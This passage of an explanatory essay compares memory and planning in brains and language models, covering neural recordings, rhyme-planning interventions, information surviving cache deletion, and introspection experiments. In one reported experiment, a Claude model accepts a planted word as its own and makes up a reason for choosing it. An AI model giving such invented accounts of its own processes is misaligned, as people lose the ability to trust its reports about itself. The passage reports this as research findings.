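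The alpha rhythm might show which item people are attending to rather than what they remember. Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, tested this with 28 people, two items and delays of one or three seconds. If the alpha rhythm preserved memories, it should have carried information about both items until the end of the delay. It reliably did so only for the item people expected to need first. Weng and colleagues infer that activity representing the other item stopped. This is plausible but relies on not finding a signal, and a better analysis had already found a signal that Wolff's group missed. EEG also adds together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it can't rule out that a few kept firing.

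### Recording hundreds of neurons at once

Newer probes record hundreds of a monkey's neurons at once, so researchers no longer have to average over trials. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024), researchers used a decoder to try to read a remembered location from moment to moment. Decoding succeeded for stretches averaging 192 milliseconds ("On" states) and failed for stretches averaging 146 milliseconds ("Off" states). In the Off states, the neurons fired at their resting rate, and the remembered location explained 0.7 percent of the variation in their firing, compared with 8.2 percent in the On states.

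Panichello and colleagues then looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within ten milliseconds of the other, a sign that they might be connected. These pairs differed depending on the place the monkey was remembering, even in the Off states. This is probably the best evidence so far that connections preserve a memory when firing rates do not, though the method infers connections from spike timing instead of measuring synapses.

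Constantinidis's group drew a different conclusion from a similar experiment. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual neurons fired intermittently, but the population as a whole kept firing. In one trial, the combined firing rate of 253 units (single neurons and small clusters) exceeded its level before the cue in 57 of 60 slices of the delay. The group found no silent gaps longer than chance would produce.

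However, they did find Off states in the information. During these lapses, which were linked to mistakes, the neurons' preference for the remembered place fell by 78 percent. But when prefrontal neurons lapsed, the preference of neurons in parietal cortex, further back in the brain, fell by only 30 percent. A memory that seems to vanish at one electrode may therefore still be active elsewhere in the brain.

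The two groups agree that the information in a small patch of cortex comes and goes within a single trial, but disagree about whether it ever disappears from the whole brain at once. The typical gap lasts less than half as long as a spoken word. Human data don't yet settle the matter. In *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,269 neurons while people kept a tone in mind. Most of the neurons that changed their firing during the wait fired less than usual. A drop in firing can carry information just as a rise can, but the classic account of persistent firing doesn't predict one.

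### How far the brain resembles a model reading its cache

A model's stored keys and values do nothing until a later query reads them. If people also store some items without sustained neural activity and reactivate them when needed, then the contrast between a brain that keeps a thought going and a model that looks things up is too simple.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) make a more specific comparison in *Key-value memory in the brain*, though mainly for memories that last longer than a few seconds. They suggest that the hippocampus stores something like keys, which are good for finding the right memory, and the neocortex stores something like values, which contain the details. This could explain why someone can recognize a face but not remember where they saw it. The face would match a key without bringing back the value. The researchers call these links speculative.

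A short calculation shows how a store made of synapses would differ from a KV cache. The simplest version adds every item to one matrix of connection strengths $M$, which fades by a factor $\lambda$ (less than one) at each step:

$$M_t=\lambda M_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Reading it with a query $q$ gives

$$M_t\,q=\sum_{s\le t}\lambda^{\,t-s}\,(k_s\cdot q)\,v_s$$

Older items come back more faintly because $\lambda^{t-s}$ shrinks with age. Items with similar keys also get mixed up. Suppose two keys have length one and a dot product of 0.3. Ignoring the fading, a query for the first item returns its value plus 0.3 times the value of the second. Attention in a transformer also returns a mixture, but the cache keeps each entry separate, so another head with a sharper query can still pick out one item. In the matrix, the items have already merged, and they become harder to separate as more arrive.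 The fixed-size recurrent layers in some newer models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, work more like this matrix than standard attention does.

People's memories fade and interfere in this way. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) notes that when people have to work as hard as they can on a second task, they can lose almost everything they were holding in mind within a few seconds. Cache entries do not fade, but fading helps by clearing away what is no longer needed.

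The similarity between people and transformers also fails for private thoughts. When a person secretly chooses a number, their words so far do not determine what it is, whether the brain stores it in firing or in synapses. In a standard transformer, the text so far determines the entire state.

In *Transformers and Cortical Waves*, Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski (2024) suggest that constantly moving waves of brain activity may do a job similar to a transformer's access to a whole sequence at once. A sight or sound can set off a wave that spreads across a region of cortex. Given the wave's speed, the distance it has travelled indicates how long ago the event happened. A snapshot of the cortex could therefore show several recent events at once, each at a distance that depends on its age.

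A single wave cannot carry context for long, since at 20 centimetres per second it would cross four centimetres of cortex in a fifth of a second. Terrence Sejnowski has since suggested, in The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*, that passing waves also strengthen synapses temporarily. In slices of cortex, 50 or more closely timed pairs of spikes produce lasting changes, while fewer pairs produce changes that fade over minutes or hours. These temporary changes would last long enough for someone to follow a lecture, but nobody has shown that waves produce them in a person listening to one. Waves also resemble transformers only in function, because a wave blurs and dies out, whereas attention can access any earlier token directly.

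### What minds do in silence

Thinking continues when people stop talking, and even when they stop trying to think. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert contacted 2,250 adults at random moments through a phone app and reported in 2010 that participants were thinking about something other than their current activity 47 percent of the time. This is good evidence that mental activity continues without any task or output, but poor evidence that a particular thought persists, because people whose minds wander have by definition stopped thinking about what they were doing.

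People also sometimes find a problem easier after putting it aside, a benefit psychologists call incubation. In 2009, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies of incubation and found a small average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who took a break would outscore one who worked straight through about 58 percent of the time. The effect was larger for tasks such as thinking of many uses for a brick than for puzzles with one right answer. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem longer before the break.

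The evidence does not clearly show that the mind keeps working on a problem unconsciously during a break. Demanding tasks during the break reduced its benefit, as they should if they use up something that unconscious work needs. But for word puzzles, an easy task helped more than rest did, although people at rest were free to keep thinking about the puzzle.

Another explanation is that a break lets people forget a bad approach. In 1991, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people word puzzles with misleading hints and found that breaks especially helped those the hints had misled. This kind of incubation doesn't require unconscious thinking, because the benefit comes from forgetting.

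Mind-wandering may supply some ideas directly. In a study published in 2019, Shelly Gable, Elizabeth Hopper and Jonathan Schooler asked physicists and professional writers to record their best idea each day. About a fifth of these ideas came while the person was doing and thinking about something unrelated to work, but minds wander so often that this may be no more than chance would give. A 2012 experiment found that people gave more creative answers after an easy task that let their minds wander, but later attempts to link mind-wandering with creativity in this way have mostly failed.

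### Giving an idle model something to do

Nothing like this happens in a model by default. Between a user's messages, the hardware usually works on other people's requests, and the user's cache stays unchanged unless the company deletes it. The model doesn't forget a bad approach or find a better one during the wait, however long it is.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen argues that this is one reason language models had produced no major breakthroughs. He proposes a program that repeatedly draws two random facts from a store, has one model look for a surprising connection between them, and has a second model judge the result. Good ideas go back into the store to be combined with others. Nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful, and Branwen guesses that running the program could cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work. His premise has been out of date since the proofs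 of 2026, but those proofs answered questions mathematicians had already asked, while he designed the program to find connections nobody would think to ask about.

Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a more modest use of idle time in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). They split mathematics problems into a description and a question, and gave a model the description first. Before it saw the question, the model wrote out inferences that might be useful. It then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer with the same accuracy. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the description.

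Both schemes would let a model think without a user asking for it or seeing it, which covers much of what people do in silence. Neither would let a thought continue between forward passes. Each daydream takes two pieces of text and produces another, and Lin and Snell's model leaves itself notes. When a person returns to a problem after lunch, their brain has changed in the meantime in ways they could not write down.

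Idle time would not help a model the way forgetting seems to help people. A wrong approach stays in the text and the cache as long as the conversation does, and more thinking only adds more text. To remove it, someone has to delete the failed attempt and restart the model from the original problem, which requires no idle time.

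## Whether models plan beyond the next word

LeCun complained that a language model writes one word after another without planning its answer. People usually have a fair idea of what a sentence will convey before they start it, even if they haven't chosen most of the words. Since 2023, researchers have looked for similar planning inside models, mostly by testing whether a model selects a later word before it writes the words leading up to it.

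### What counts as a plan

The easiest test is to train a probe on a model's vectors at one token and see whether the probe can predict a token the model writes later. If it can, the vectors already contain information about the later output, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task doesn't require a plan.

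Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word beyond the next token and that this representation causes the model to write that word. Researchers can test this causal link only by intervening, for example by removing the representation to see whether the word disappears. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one.

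Given "The capital of Texas", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. The second condition fails because the next word is "is" whatever the capital may be. Requiring both conditions is stricter than the everyday meaning of "planning", since a person who says the sentence presumably has Austin in mind from the start. The first condition matters more for whether a thought lasts from one token to the next. Meeting the second would show that the thought also affects other words.

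The earliest studies looked only for information about later tokens. *Future Lens*, published in 2023, found that a single vector often contains some information about several of the tokens that follow. In 2024, Wu and colleagues asked whether models store this information specifically for later use (pre-caching) or whether it is a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). In their task, which involved the sines of numbers, probes detected each number's own sine after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as one would expect from pre-caching.

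This distinction is different from whether the model has a plan. A stored sine is a fact about the input and does not commit the model to any output. If a model thinks ahead to "accountant" and therefore writes "an", its representation of "accountant" is a plan, but it also counts as a breadcrumb because it is immediately useful.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of that line without a rhyme in mind and looked for one only at the end.

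To find out, the researchers trained a second network to break the model's activity down into about 30 million features, most of which respond to something recognizable, such as a particular word or sound. They traced the features that had contributed to "rabbit". At the word "it", features for the sound of the rhyme were active. These features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

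The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the newline, and the model wrote that his hunger "was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor makes much sense here, "green" became a likely ending. The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

The words in between changed too. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that suited "habit". Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions therefore hold in this example.

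In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model normally wrote about a "peaceful night". It wrote about a meadow with "green" injected and "a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected.

The 70 percent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that the researchers inserted, not how often it forms one itself. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The true share could be higher, since their method misses some features, or the model may not plan every line.

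Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. Most later studies use models with public weights, and most of those models are fairly small.

### Predicting a response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about entire responses rather than a single rhyming word. They trained probes on a model's vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict how long the response would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be right.

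The probes did better than chance on all of these, in eight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They also worked to some extent on prompts from a different dataset. Within each family of models, larger ones gave better results. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, though they acknowledge that they had not tested whether the information affects the response. Much of it has a simpler explanation. A probe can predict the length of a response quite well by recognizing the kind of question, because explaining why oceans matter takes more words than naming a capital city.

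Hanna and Ameisen ran the missing test on the story task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probe of Llama 3 8B, one of Dong's models, scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) at nearly every layer, which confirmed the original finding. Then they replaced all the vectors at the last token of one prompt with the vectors from a second prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice had been stored there, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story. It did so less than 10 percent of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.

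The sentences gave little sign of preparation either. In one story about polishing a car, the model introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals. The model may have based its choice on the earlier words of the prompt, which the researchers had not changed. In that case, the probe had found a good forecast of the animal, made from the same words the model would later use to choose it.

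Dong and colleagues also probed the model partway through its responses. The probes' accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose towards the end, which they interpret as an initial plan followed by more local writing. But they had trained these probes on the end of the prompt, so the dip might mean only that the model represents the same information differently once it is writing.

### Planning and improvising in small models

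In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) built a procedure for telling planning from improvisation. They find a feature that points to a specific later word, then suppress it at an early token. They say the model was planning if the next word changes, some of the words in between change, and the later word disappears. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation.

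They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met their standard for planning. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the final step, when the model combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model began its program with the name of the list, `digits`, and then sorted the list. A feature for "sort" was already active before the model wrote `digits`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

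Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the researchers traced a plan to write the "2" back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. In the usual wording of this task, "find" comes before "tetrahedral", so the computation at "find" could not depend on which formula was needed. Suppressing the feature ruined the program, but an intervention can ruin a program without removing a plan.

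Hanna and Ameisen used a simpler test with more examples. A model that describes someone who handles financial records as "an accountant" has to choose "an" to fit a word it hasn't written yet. They tried 458 such descriptions on the Qwen 3 family. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

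Features for the coming noun were active just before the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. The small models failed even though they could find the later word. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, they worked out that one dog remained and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

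The plan extends only two tokens ahead here, and planning doesn't appear in every task of this kind. Choosing between *el* and *la* before a Spanish noun also requires anticipating the noun, but the models did worse at this task, and changing the few relevant features had little effect.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the next prediction still follows "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In later reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written itself and does have to continue from its mistakes. If they are right, models with a lot of reinforcement learning may plan more than the small Qwen models do.

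### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets than the Anthropic study had. Their largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line, but the model showed little sign of using them when it began the second. Other features later indicated that the second line was almost over and directed attention back to the first, where the sound was stored.

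When they replaced the stored sound with another one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so the first condition held. To test the second, they removed the last word from the original lines and from the lines written with the new rhyme, then had the model fill in both while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme equally often in both, so the changed words in between had not made the model more likely to produce it.

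Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They collected first lines ending in each of ten rhymes and computed a vector for switching from rhyme $A$ to rhyme $B$:

$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the average of the model's vectors at the last word, in one layer, over lines that end in rhyme $A$. When $s_{A\to B}$ was added at that one token, the model usually produced rhyme $B$ about as often as it normally rhymed. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote of a house "enduring every trick". When it was steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead.

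They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what was left. Every model supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have favoured it. The same happened with lines written under the intervention, even though the vector was no longer being added.

The two results are compatible, because the tests gave the models different information. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which strongly favoured that rhyme whatever words came before it. A small contribution from those words would have been hard to detect. Maar and colleagues kept only those words, which makes their test much more sensitive. Together, the studies suggest that open models do lead up to their rhymes, but only weakly.

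Even that may be slightly too generous, because words that rhyme can also have related meanings, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. A vector averaged over lines ending in these words could therefore steer the model towards a topic as well as a sound. A line about darkness would then make "night" likely without any plan to rhyme.

The results also depend on what counts as a plan. Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature for one particular word, while Maar and colleagues tested for any word with the right sound. A model that stores only the sound would fail the first test but could pass the second. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features for specific words in their larger models, but these seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night" rather than whole lines.

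### Where the rhyme is stored

If the first line ends in "fright" and researchers replace the model's vectors at that word with those for "fear", they have more or less edited the prompt. Even a model that never plans ahead, and looks up what to rhyme with only at the last moment, would switch to the new rhyme. Changing the vectors at the newline is more informative, because the newline has no sound of its own and any rhyme stored there must have come from somewhere else.

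*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 models. Probes at the newline could predict the coming rhyme, particularly in the largest models. Ma and Rui then replaced the vectors at one position, in every layer, with vectors from a run on a different first line, and counted how often the second line rhymed with that line instead. The table gives some of their results, each from 100 completions.

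| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information it had stored at the newline. A probe could also read the rhyme there in the large Qwen and Llama models, but changing that information made practically no difference. This is the clearest case so far of information that looks like a plan but has so little effect.

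Ma and Rui tracked how information about the rhyme moved through Gemma 3 27B. Changes at the last word affected the rhyme when made in the early layers, but stopped doing so around layer 30 of 62, just as changes at the newline began to affect it. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. The percentages are rough because the researchers used only five pairs of first lines, but the contrast with the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. Maar and colleagues had also found that the newline mattered in Gemma 3 27B and in the older, smaller Gemma 2 9B, so size alone doesn't explain which models use it.

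In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's experiment in two smaller models, adding a feature for "around" at each token of a poem in turn. Adding it at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, while adding it at the others hardly changed the probability. Since "around" would have been the next word after the last token, this shows only that the feature can influence the next prediction. Jacopin later added a note to the paper saying that changes at the newline have no effect in these models.

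### How far ahead, and how reliably

In ordinary prose, information about later words fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained probes on varied text and found that by eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away. Models seem to prepare distant words mainly when the task makes those words important early on.

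Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks more systematically, using small models they had trained themselves. They sorted a model's internal states into a limited number of types and measured the mutual information between the states before it began writing and its state at each later token. For two sets of types $A$ and $B$, this is

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

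The mutual information between two things is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. In an artificial language with strict grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. But when the model had to find a route through a network of points, its early states contained more information about the second point on a short route than about the first. This makes sense because the right first step depends on where it leads, and working backwards from the goal is a good way to find it.

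Each network also had a second correct route, which the model didn't take, and a false one. On short routes, the early states of a model with ordinary training shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the false one. On longer routes, which the model solved only 60 percent of the time, the ratio was about 1.5. So the model may consider more than one solution before it commits to one. But the researchers didn't change anything inside the models, so they can't say whether the extra information affected the choice.

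An early plan may also be a poor guide to what the model finally does. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model weighs possible responses $s$ to a prompt $I$ roughly according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s)$$

When the prompt leaves the task unclear, the general expectations in $P(s)$ mostly determine the model's first plan, which may be wrong. As the model writes, its own text makes the task clearer and the plan shifts.

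In one experiment, researchers asked two models to keep guessing the heights of random British adults, and used the models' vectors to predict later guesses. Predictions were less accurate for guesses further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved greatly as the list grew. In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list. When the curve's true mean was 10, the first numbers Llama 3.1 8B added averaged −1.9. When it had written the 64 numbers itself, the first numbers it added averaged 9.4.

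The second result did not hold in every case. At a mean of −30, Llama's first numbers were further off when it continued from its own text, and Qwen 2.5 7B showed no significant difference at any mean. The first experiment's result could also be explained without planning. The models always chose the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive lists, and a repetitive list is easy to predict whether or not the model has a plan.

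If a plan changes during writing, a transformer has to store the new version at later tokens because it can't revise the vectors at earlier ones. The vectors at the end of the prompt would then show the model's initial plan, which is less useful for predicting what it will write.

### Whether every good predictor seems to plan

Sloan argued that looking ahead is simply part of predicting the next token. Yan and colleagues cite a mathematical argument to similar effect. In the accountant example, the probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of every way of continuing with "an":

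$$P(\text{an})=\sum_{w}P(\text{an},w)$$

where $w$ is the word that follows. A model that predicts "an" perfectly must therefore give it the same probability as a model that considers every possible noun. From the outside, both look as if they plan.

But the equation holds for any set of probabilities, even one taken from a table of word counts, so it can't show how a model arrives at them. A model could learn that "an" often follows descriptions of financial work without representing "accountant". Qwen 3 evidently does use a representation of "accountant", because suppressing the features for that word makes "an" less likely.

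Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features favour "an" directly, as a kind of word association. They changed the features for the noun while holding the model's other features fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the noun features normally act through other features that select the article, as one would expect if the model chose the article to fit the noun.

The objection is a good reason to distrust evidence from outputs or probes alone. But once an intervention shows that a later word affects an earlier one, the process is planning even if it is also prediction. A model may plan the rhyme because planning helps it predict the line well.

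### Stored once or worked out again

Even a model that plans its rhymes might work out the same rhyme again in each forward pass, as Sloan's view allows. A probe cannot rule this out, because it would find the rhyme at every token whether the model recomputed it or reused what it had stored. To test this, researchers have to change what the model stored at one early token, leave the text unchanged and see what the model writes several tokens later. If every pass worked out the rhyme from the words "grab it", the change would not affect the later text.

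In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, changing the vectors stored at the newline changed the later words. The original rhyme still fit the text, but the model wrote towards a different one, so it was using a plan held in those vectors. In Hanna and Ameisen's animal experiment, however, the replacement vectors had little effect, so the model either worked out the animal later or relied on something stored at another token.

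Most open models in the couplet experiments fall between these two cases. They store the sound of the first line's last word, as they would have to just to read the line. Later positions look it up, and the model works out at each token what to do with it. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, although what they retrieve usually affects the output only towards the end of that line. In four examples, copying only these two heads' outputs from a run with a changed rhyme into a normal run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the change's effect on the next word.

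The model can also recover part of the plan from the words already written. After "His hunger was like a starving", few words make sense, and an animal is an obvious choice. For "an accountant", the experiments show that the model represents the noun before it writes "an". After that, it could either retrieve the noun or work it out again from the description, and nobody has determined which it does.

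## Whether models draw on what they computed at earlier tokens

In the rhyming experiments, researchers changed the vectors and left the text alone to test whether models use stored results. They can also delete a passage of text and keep the vectors stored at later tokens. If the model can still use information from the deleted passage, it must have found that information in those vectors.

### Reasoning that the program erases

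*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run at Microsoft during a search for ways to save memory. The researchers trained models to divide their chain of thought into blocks and to write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and its memento 194. Once a memento is complete, the program deletes the block's keys and values. The model continues from the problem, the mementos and the block it is writing.

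The model can still read the block while it writes the memento, so the memento's keys and values may hold information that its words leave out. To test whether this matters, the researchers ran a trained version of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They either kept the mementos' original keys and values or recomputed them from the same words without the blocks. Accuracy was 66.1 percent with the original keys and values and 50.8 percent with the recomputed ones.

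The lower figure is uncertain by about three points because it comes from only eight attempts per problem, but the gap is far larger than that. A more serious problem is that the model was never trained on recomputed mementos. A model trained to restart from its own summaries might write fuller ones and lose less. So the result shows that this model relied on its stored vectors for information that the words didn't contain, but not that every model must.

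The researchers also hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a probe to read the digits from the vectors of mementos that didn't contain it. Guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. The probe got 60 to 70 percent of the digits right from that block's own memento. It got 26.7 percent in Qwen3-8B and 23.0 percent in Qwen3-32B from the next memento, which had no access to the block. It got 10 percent from a memento that came before the block.

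In Qwen3-8B, the passcode was practically undetectable at that next memento in the fourth layer (10.8 percent) and clearest in the last (26.5 percent). This fits the rule that results only move up through the layers, because the passcode has to reach the first memento in one layer before it can reach the next memento in a higher one.

The model did not need the passcode, so the probe shows only that information survives. *Memento*, a blog post on the same work, describes a tiny transformer in which the leak stayed constant during training while accuracy on the task rose from 77 to 95 percent. It concludes that the leak is a by-product of the architecture and not a learned skill. The evidence that a model uses the leaked information is the drop in its mathematics score.

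### When the remaining text no longer determines the cache

A program can rebuild a cache exactly only if all the text is still there. Let $B$ be a deleted block and $x_s$ a token in the memento after it. The stored entry at $x_s$ and the entry that a fresh run would produce are

$$c_s=f(x_1,\dots,B,\dots,x_s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c'_s=f(x_1,\dots,x_s\ \text{without}\ B)$$

They are equal only if the block made no difference to how the model processed $x_s$. Someone could still reproduce $c_s$ by running the model over the full original text and making the same deletions at the same points, but could not do so from the remaining text alone.

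The same thing happens when a program keeps only the latest part of a long text. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a cache that kept only the latest 512 tokens. Each text introduced a secret code such as "NG", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended with a question about the code. A model was right if it gave the correct code a higher probability than three alternatives, so guessing would score 25 percent.

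When the researchers recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of text, the models could only guess the code once it was no longer in those tokens. Some models did much better when they could use the stored vectors.

| Model | Correct with the code 2 tokens outside the window | Correct with the code 10 tokens outside |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near 25% |
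| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

The models must have retrieved the code from vectors stored at later words, most of which were filler unrelated to it. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have layers that attend only to a recent window, which may have led them to pass information along. But the five models differ in many other ways, and Llama has no such layers.

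In each layer, information can travel at most 511 positions through a window of 512. A model with 32 layers could in principle carry information across $32\times 511 = 16{,}352$ tokens, but in practice the range was much shorter. In a harder test, the text first specified which marker would come before the code. At least 512 tokens of filler followed, then the marker and the code, then more filler until the code had left the window. Muse Glimmer was right 62.9 percent of the time and Mistral 39.9 percent, while the other three were close to chance. Picking one of four codes takes only two bits, so even the higher scores don't show that the models carry much information forward.

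Developers can train a model to remember deleted text. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed-size recurrent state beside the cache and trains the model to answer questions from that state after the relevant text has been deleted.

### A word put in the model's mouth

In ordinary use, a model can still read the earlier text, so it could ignore what it computed at those tokens and work from the words again. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models do this when they judge their own answers. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident.

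Lindsey then added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant, and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned its answer less often when the added vector matched the forced word than when it was for an unrelated word. Adding the matching vector later, in the question about whether the model had meant the word, did not have this effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest change of the nine models tested, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

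The text was the same with and without the planted vector, so the model's judgement depended on what it had stored. It is less clear whether the model was consulting a record of what it had intended to say. A "bread" vector spread over the sentence might have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer when the model checked afterwards. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence, which shows that the vector had not overwritten the words, but it could still have added an association with bread.

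### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He compared the model's vectors at each token it wrote with a vector for that word. Across 16 random word-sentence pairs, Opus 4.1 on average represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. All nine models showed this difference. Even when told not to think about the word, Opus 4.1 often represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction to do so.

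In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word faded to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the trace was still present at the final layer.

This resembles a person talking about one thing while thinking about another. But the word "aquariums" was in the instructions, so the model could have looked it up again at every token. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which the instruction to think about a word marks it as worth attending to. The trace was also strong at some tokens and weak at others. So the experiment shows that a model can represent something it isn't writing about, but it doesn't show that the model carries the thought from one token to the next. Lindsey also concedes that the trace could be a by-product of preparing to write about the word, although the prompt told the model not to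 write anything else.

### Replications and doubts

Most of the follow-up work concerns a different part of Lindsey's study, in which he told the model that he might plant a concept and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the concept and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported one. However, the planted vector stayed in place while the model replied, so the model might have detected it in its current activations rather than in stored ones.

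Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out by planting the concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, and removing it before they asked about it. When they asked without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with a planted concept and 0.2 percent without. When the prompt also explained how a model could read its earlier vectors, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent. They could also partly identify which of nine concepts they had planted using readings from one of the last layers. With the best prompt, these readings identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

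These results depend heavily on the prompt. With a vaguer question, the model did best when meaningless filler text came first. The explanation that helped this model made Llama 3.3 70B perform worse.

Other researchers doubt that the models are observing their own states. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment on open models. The models could notice that a concept had been planted, but they often named the wrong one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too. Singh and colleagues infer that the models notice something unusual, whatever its cause.

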